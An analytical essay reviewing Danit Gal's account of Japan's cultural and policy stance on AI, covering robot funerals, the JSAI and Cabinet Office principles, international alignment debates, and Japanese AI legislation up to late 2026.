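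The funerals for Aibo robot dogs mix custom and business. White and Katsuno describe a 2018 service for 109 of the robots at a rural temple. A repair firm had arranged the ceremonies with the priest, and its employees outnumbered the owners. Afterwards the employees packed up the robots to use as spare parts. The priest insisted that no other priest held a ceremony like his, but Japan has held memorial services for worn-out sewing needles since at least the Edo period, which began in 1603. Religion gave the event its form, even if it does not explain why people wanted a ceremony. Many owners were truly attached to their dogs.

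This criticism weakens Gal's explanation more than her observations, since Pepper, Gatebox and the funerals exist whatever caused them. But if marketing and an ageing population explain them better than Shinto does, Japan's place on the spectrum is not deeply rooted in its culture and could change within a few years. The surveys also make it doubtful that the Japanese public leans as far towards seeing AI as a partner as the products suggest.

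Including "the Japanese view" in international rules raises a harder problem, because an appeal to cultural difference can protect powerful people from critics in their own country. Kureha cites the anthropologist Jennifer Robertson, who interviewed Japanese roboticists. When she raised women's work, some of them cut her off by calling it a Western way of thinking. Robertson also describes how a Japanese city gave the robot seal Paro a family register, which foreign residents cannot have unless they become citizens. An international body therefore has to ask who within a country is appealing to cultural difference.

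### AI companions since the chapter

South Korea, Gal's leading example of a state that treats AI as a tool, has since become harder to classify. Taipei Times (2026) reports that government-led welfare programmes there have given elderly people 14,000 Hyodol devices, baby-sized plush companion dolls that talk using ChatGPT. Gray (2026), in *Living with Robots, Life with Robots*, describes Japanese institutions and public initiatives that treat robots as potential partners in daily life, which is closer to what Gal would have expected.

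The paradox is no longer especially East Asian, if it ever was. Researchers writing in Western News argue that leading AI companies promise tools for discovery but have released chatbots that act first as "friends, lovers and therapists". If people who treat a chatbot as a friend turn out to be lonelier than others, that would fit the fear of antisocial technology, but it could also be because lonely people are more likely to seek such a friend.

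In December 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personalities and form emotional bonds with users. Providers would have to make clear that the user is talking to an AI, suggest a break after two hours of continuous use, and step in when someone shows signs of dependence. The draft goes well beyond the published principles available to Gal in 2019. The disclosure requirement will probably have the least effect, because most of the people who fell in love with XiaoIce presumably knew it was a program.

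## Japan and the risk of aligning too closely with Western principles

Japan is fond of AI companions, but it has signed international principles that treat AI as a tool. Gal examined how it manages this in *Japan's Role in Multilateralism on AI Governance* (2021), an article in *AI Principles to Practice*, a special issue that Arisa Ema of the University of Tokyo edited for the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI). Gal thinks Japan faces two opposite risks. It could develop AI so differently from everyone else that it ends up isolated, or it could follow a mostly Western consensus so closely that it marginalises its own approach. She calls the second risk over-alignment.

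### Society 5.0 and AI as a member of society

Gal calls Japan a "uniquely AI-embracing society". She gives the religious and cultural reasons from her chapter on East Asia and adds government policy and economics.

The main policy is Society 5.0, which the government introduced in its science and technology plan of January 2016. It is called 5.0 because it would follow hunter-gatherer, agricultural, industrial and information societies. People would live and evolve alongside robots and AI, and technology built into public infrastructure would anticipate and meet their needs. Japan has a strong economic motive for the policy. By October 2019 its population had fallen for nine years in a row, and machines could make up for missing workers without more immigration, which is politically contentious.

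Gal's most unusual evidence is article 9 of JSAI's (2017) ethical guidelines for its members. It requires AI to follow the same rules as the researchers "in order to become a member or a quasi-member of society". Gal says this gives AI a chance to join society and makes the idea seem normal.

JSAI's ethics committee was more tentative when it explained Article 9 in February 2017. It compared the article to Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics and said that cartoons such as Astro Boy made it easy for Japanese people to imagine AI as a member of society. The committee wanted to start a discussion about what membership would mean and had no immediate plan to enforce any of the guidelines. Article 9 is therefore weak evidence of how Japan governs AI, although it is good evidence of what Japanese researchers were comfortable publishing.

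### The Social Principles of Human-Centric AI

The government's own principles, the Cabinet Office's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI* (March 2019), have no equivalent of article 9. They describe AI as a tool and say that people must decide for themselves how to use it. They also warn against a society where people are "overly dependent on AI", and present this as a matter of human dignity.

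Gal sees a contradiction between these warnings and the way Japanese society has welcomed AI. She reports that Takehiro Ohya, a law professor at Keio University, said the warnings and the human-centric language were intended to bring Japan closer to Western understandings of AI's place in society. Ohya sat on the council, so he was well placed to know. But an official could also worry, without any European influence, about lonely people depending on chatbots.

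*The Development of AI Ethics in Japan* (Wright, 2023) supports Ohya's view in more detail. Wright interviewed three experts who had served on the government's AI ethics committees. One said that an earlier set of ministry principles combined existing ones from the IEEE and the Future of Life Institute. Another, who was on the council, said that it had compared and merged foreign texts and wanted a result that both the United States and China could accept. Wright does not name his interviewees, and he and Ohya belonged to the same research project, so the interviews may not independently confirm Ohya's view. The council's minutes are better evidence, and show members comparing their wording closely with the European Commission's guidelines.

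The council also debated a ban on military AI, a "uniquely Japanese" principle that came from Article 9 of Japan's constitution, which renounces war. According to Wright's interviewee, the council dropped it so that other countries could agree to the principles, and because members were nervous about putting something so political in an official document. This is the clearest known case of a Japanese idea being dropped for the sake of international consensus. Gal does not mention it, and it is unrelated to robots or Shinto.

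### Isolation and over-alignment

Gal credits Japan with a leading role in several multilateral efforts. Japan helped prepare the OECD's AI recommendations of May 2019 and hosted the G20 meeting that adopted principles based on them a month later. It sat on the steering committee of the Global Partnership on AI and co-chaired the partnership's working group on the future of work. It was also an observer on the Council of Europe's AI committee and funded one of the committee's publications.

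Japan's influence may have been considerable. According to a timeline by the American think tank CSIS (2025), a Japanese ministry had draft AI principles in April 2016, three years before the OECD adopted its own. All three of Wright's interviewees said that Japanese documents influenced the OECD's principles, although they were talking about their own work. If they are right, Japan helped write the consensus that it now risks following too closely, even if much of the content first came from American organisations.

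Gal illustrates the risk of isolation with Japan's mobile phones. In her account, Japan rushed to build its own 3G network, and other countries then settled on a different standard. Japanese phones became unmarketable abroad, and foreign phones had compatibility problems in Japan. People in Japan called this the Galápagos syndrome, after the Pacific islands whose animals evolved in isolation. The trouble actually began earlier, with a second-generation standard that no other country adopted.

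The comparison between phones and AI principles is loose, because a phone built for the wrong network cannot connect, while a companion robot still works in a country whose principles define it as a tool. Isolation is a serious commercial risk mainly when principles become law. Wright, for example, thought Japan might seek an arrangement with the EU over the AI Act, as it had for data protection.

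Japan could align too closely with Western principles if foreign governments demanded changes in its domestic market as a condition of its international position. Gal thinks this would marginalise Japan's heritage and damage Society 5.0, which depends on people accepting AI in their daily lives.

In 2021 Gal thought Japan was avoiding both risks. It had learned from its experience with mobile phones and was seeking agreement with other countries early. It had also concentrated on "trustworthy" AI, and its pragmatic approach had not yet conflicted with what people did in Japan. She thought this could change because policymakers worried about over-dependence on AI and romantic attachment to it, and because criticism of AI products designed for social roles was growing.

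Japan may have managed this balance only because the principles it had signed were not binding and so required very few changes at home. In her commentary on the special issue, Ema says that Japanese companies had very little sensitivity to fairness, accountability and transparency, and that groups of experts made the decisions from the top down. Wright calls the result "ethics-washing on a national scale". If they are right, Japan had mostly kept its two approaches apart, and binding rules would test whether it could balance them.

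### What uniform principles leave out

Jecker and Nakazawa (2022), in *Bridging East-West Differences in Ethics Guidance for AI and Robotics*, argue that international guidelines neglect Japan's optimism about technology. They start from the eleven values in Jobin and colleagues' review. Most guidelines in the review include transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, all of which are mainly about preventing something bad. Fewer include the six positive values: doing good, freedom and autonomy, trust, sustainability, dignity and solidarity.

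Jecker and Nakazawa associate the cautious values with the West, where fiction from *R.U.R.* to *Terminator* portrayed robots as a threat, and the positive ones with Japan, where post-war comics portrayed them as protectors. They favor combining the two lists, using Western attention to worst cases to restrain Japanese enthusiasm, and Japanese optimism as a reminder that some risks are worth taking.

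They are right that something is missing, because a regulator whose guidelines list only harms has little reason to approve a care robot that would improve an old man's life. Uniform rules also make it harder to learn from experience. If no country may try robots as carers, nobody finds out how well they work.

But their sorting of values by country is unconvincing. They count dignity as a Japanese value, whereas Ohya thought the warnings about dignity were there to please the West. Freedom and autonomy are also part of European thought. They cite a 2020 Pew survey in which 65% of Japanese respondents said AI had been good for society, compared with 47% of Americans. But Singapore, South Korea, India and Taiwan all scored higher than Japan, so the optimism is real but not especially Japanese. They illustrate Japan's values with a government research programme that includes work on quantum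 computers and cows that emit less methane, which many Western funding agencies would also support.

Younas (2025) argues in *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics* that ethical values take shape when traditions meet, so cultures should write principles together from the outset. Younas rejects the idea that each culture has a fixed set of values to defend or to merge with everyone else's. The evidence is a database of more than 100 sets of principles from around the world, which share themes such as fairness and safety and increasingly refer to one another. But copying would produce the same pattern, and Wright's interviewees describe something quite close to copying.

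The proposal is more useful as advice on procedure. Japan's council removed the ban on military AI before any foreign negotiator had to respond to it. If Japan had proposed the ban internationally, other countries might well have refused, but they would have had to give reasons. The removal also suggests that a country can align too closely with Western principles without the foreign demands Gal worried about, since its government can anticipate objections and give way in advance.

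At least one project has tried something like Younas's procedure. The white paper *Ethics and Empathy-Based Human-AI Partnering* reports on two workshops in Tokyo in June 2024, which gathered Japanese and regional views on AI that imitates empathy and on partnerships between people and AI. The workshops were meant to inform an ethical technical standard. This kind of standards work deals directly with the partner-like products Gal wrote about, which general principles barely address.

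### When outside criticism is right

Goffi (2021), in *Escaping the Western Cosm-Ethical Hegemony*, would leave far more to each culture. He denies that universal values exist and accuses Western institutions of using ethical language as make-up for their commercial interests, a practice he calls "cosm-ethics". His main example is the EU, which in his view cannot match American or Chinese technology and so competes by setting norms. He wants each community to decide what role AI should have in it, with a neutral body to mediate when communities disagree.

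Goffi's suspicion about motives is reasonable, but it applies to Japan too. Wright thinks the Japanese government cared about being seen as a leader, especially by the Japanese public. Goffi also appeals to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to defend cultural diversity, which is odd for someone who thinks there are no universal values.

A harder question for Goffi is who decides on a community's behalf. JSAI's ethics committee exists because of a row over the cover of the society's journal. The editorial board held a competition among members and chose a picture of a humanoid maid, a young woman with a broom in one hand and a book in the other. Many people on social media called it sexist, and Ema persuaded the society to set up the committee, though its guidelines did not end up mentioning sexism. If the AI researchers were the relevant community, they had already decided, under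 an overwhelmingly male leadership. The critics were right wherever they lived, because the picture was about the place of women and women had little say in choosing it.

This suggests, as a rough test, that a local practice deserves protection when the people it burdens have accepted the burden and remain free to object. A funeral for a robot dog easily meets this test, because the owners choose it and it does not harm foreigners who disapprove. Gatebox's holographic wife is a harder case because women who object to its picture of marriage have not agreed to it, even though the buyer has.

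Outsiders' criticism is weakest when they object to something only because it seems strange. Ema says that the idea of people and artefacts living together is "extremely alarming" abroad, especially in Western countries. That alarm may be a good reason to look for harm, but critics still have to identify actual harm.

### Who speaks for Japan?

Gal treats Japanese religion, cartoons and government policy as if they expressed the same culture. Wright's interviewees were less sure. They disagreed about "AI network society", a phrase from the ministry's early principles. One thought it reflected a Japanese way of thinking in which people and machines depend on each other. Another said that three ministries had been fighting over AI, and the communications ministry had added the word "network" to claim AI for itself. A foreign delegate who heard only the first explanation might see a cultural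 belief in a phrase that may have come from a dispute between ministries.

The council behind the Social Principles consisted mostly of professors, research managers and executives from companies such as Toyota and Hitachi. Ema, a member, notes that only 13.8% of the members were women. Although the council consulted the public before publishing, the principles are better evidence of what this group could agree on than of what Japanese people think about AI.

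The circle is small abroad as well. Ema writes that she sometimes met the same people at different international meetings, and that few Japanese took part. A country can therefore be represented in every forum by the same few people. She admits that her own special issue also drew on a small circle, because she had about a month and asked people she knew, mainly from Europe and the United States.

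Ema also remembers a Japanese official complaining that such a diverse group, meeting without an agenda, could not achieve anything productive. The belief Gal had criticised, that more participants make agreement harder, is evidently also held outside the West.

### Japanese policy since 2021

Gal expected Japan's way of taking part in AI governance to become more visible, and it did. In 2023 Japan hosted the summit of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, which led to the Hiroshima AI Process on generative AI. Later that year, the G7 agreed on guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers. Japan showed leadership, but every other G7 member is Western, so the process did little to show whether Japan could win support for ideas the West does not share.

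So far, Japan has aligned with the West much more in its principles than in its law, and it has not copied Europe's binding rules. Its AI law of May 2025 is mainly intended to promote the use of AI and gives the government only weak powers to investigate companies and offer them guidance. In a guideline of January 2026, the Cabinet Office (2026) still relied on voluntary action and the 2019 Social Principles, and declined to set a single standard for appropriate AI.

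Some of the pressure to align has come from Japanese politicians. In 2023 the governing Liberal Democratic Party called for an approach closer to those of the United States, China and the EU, partly to make Japan more competitive. The government's AI plan of December 2025 reflects the same worry about competitiveness. The law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2026) reports that AI use in daily life and business remains limited in Japan and that investment is behind. This fits poorly with Gal's description of Japan as a "uniquely AI-embracing society" and suggests that affection for robots does not lead people to use AI at work.

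Japan is now preparing stricter AI rules. On 18 November 2026, a government working group proposed duties for providers of powerful AI that criminals could misuse for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological or nuclear terrorism. These providers, including foreign companies, would have to take safety measures and report to the state, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026). Only those that failed to report or disobeyed an order would face penalties. Nine days later, a government panel outlined a bill, apparently with OpenAI and Anthropic in mind, according to Jiji Press's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026).

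This is almost the reverse of the clash Gal feared. The bill responds to the rise in cyberattacks that use AI, not to foreign disapproval of Japanese companions, and Japan is setting the conditions for foreign companies. It had already done so in August, when it issued principles on disclosing training data. The Japan Times' *Government urges AI firms to disclose learning data* (2026) reports that these principles also apply to overseas firms operating in Japan.

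Foreign products may now be more likely than foreign governments to align Japan too closely with Western principles. The company behind an American chatbot decides how far the chatbot may act as a friend or partner to users in Japan, probably without consulting anyone there. The proposed duties are aimed at cyberattacks and weapons, so they would leave that decision with the company.
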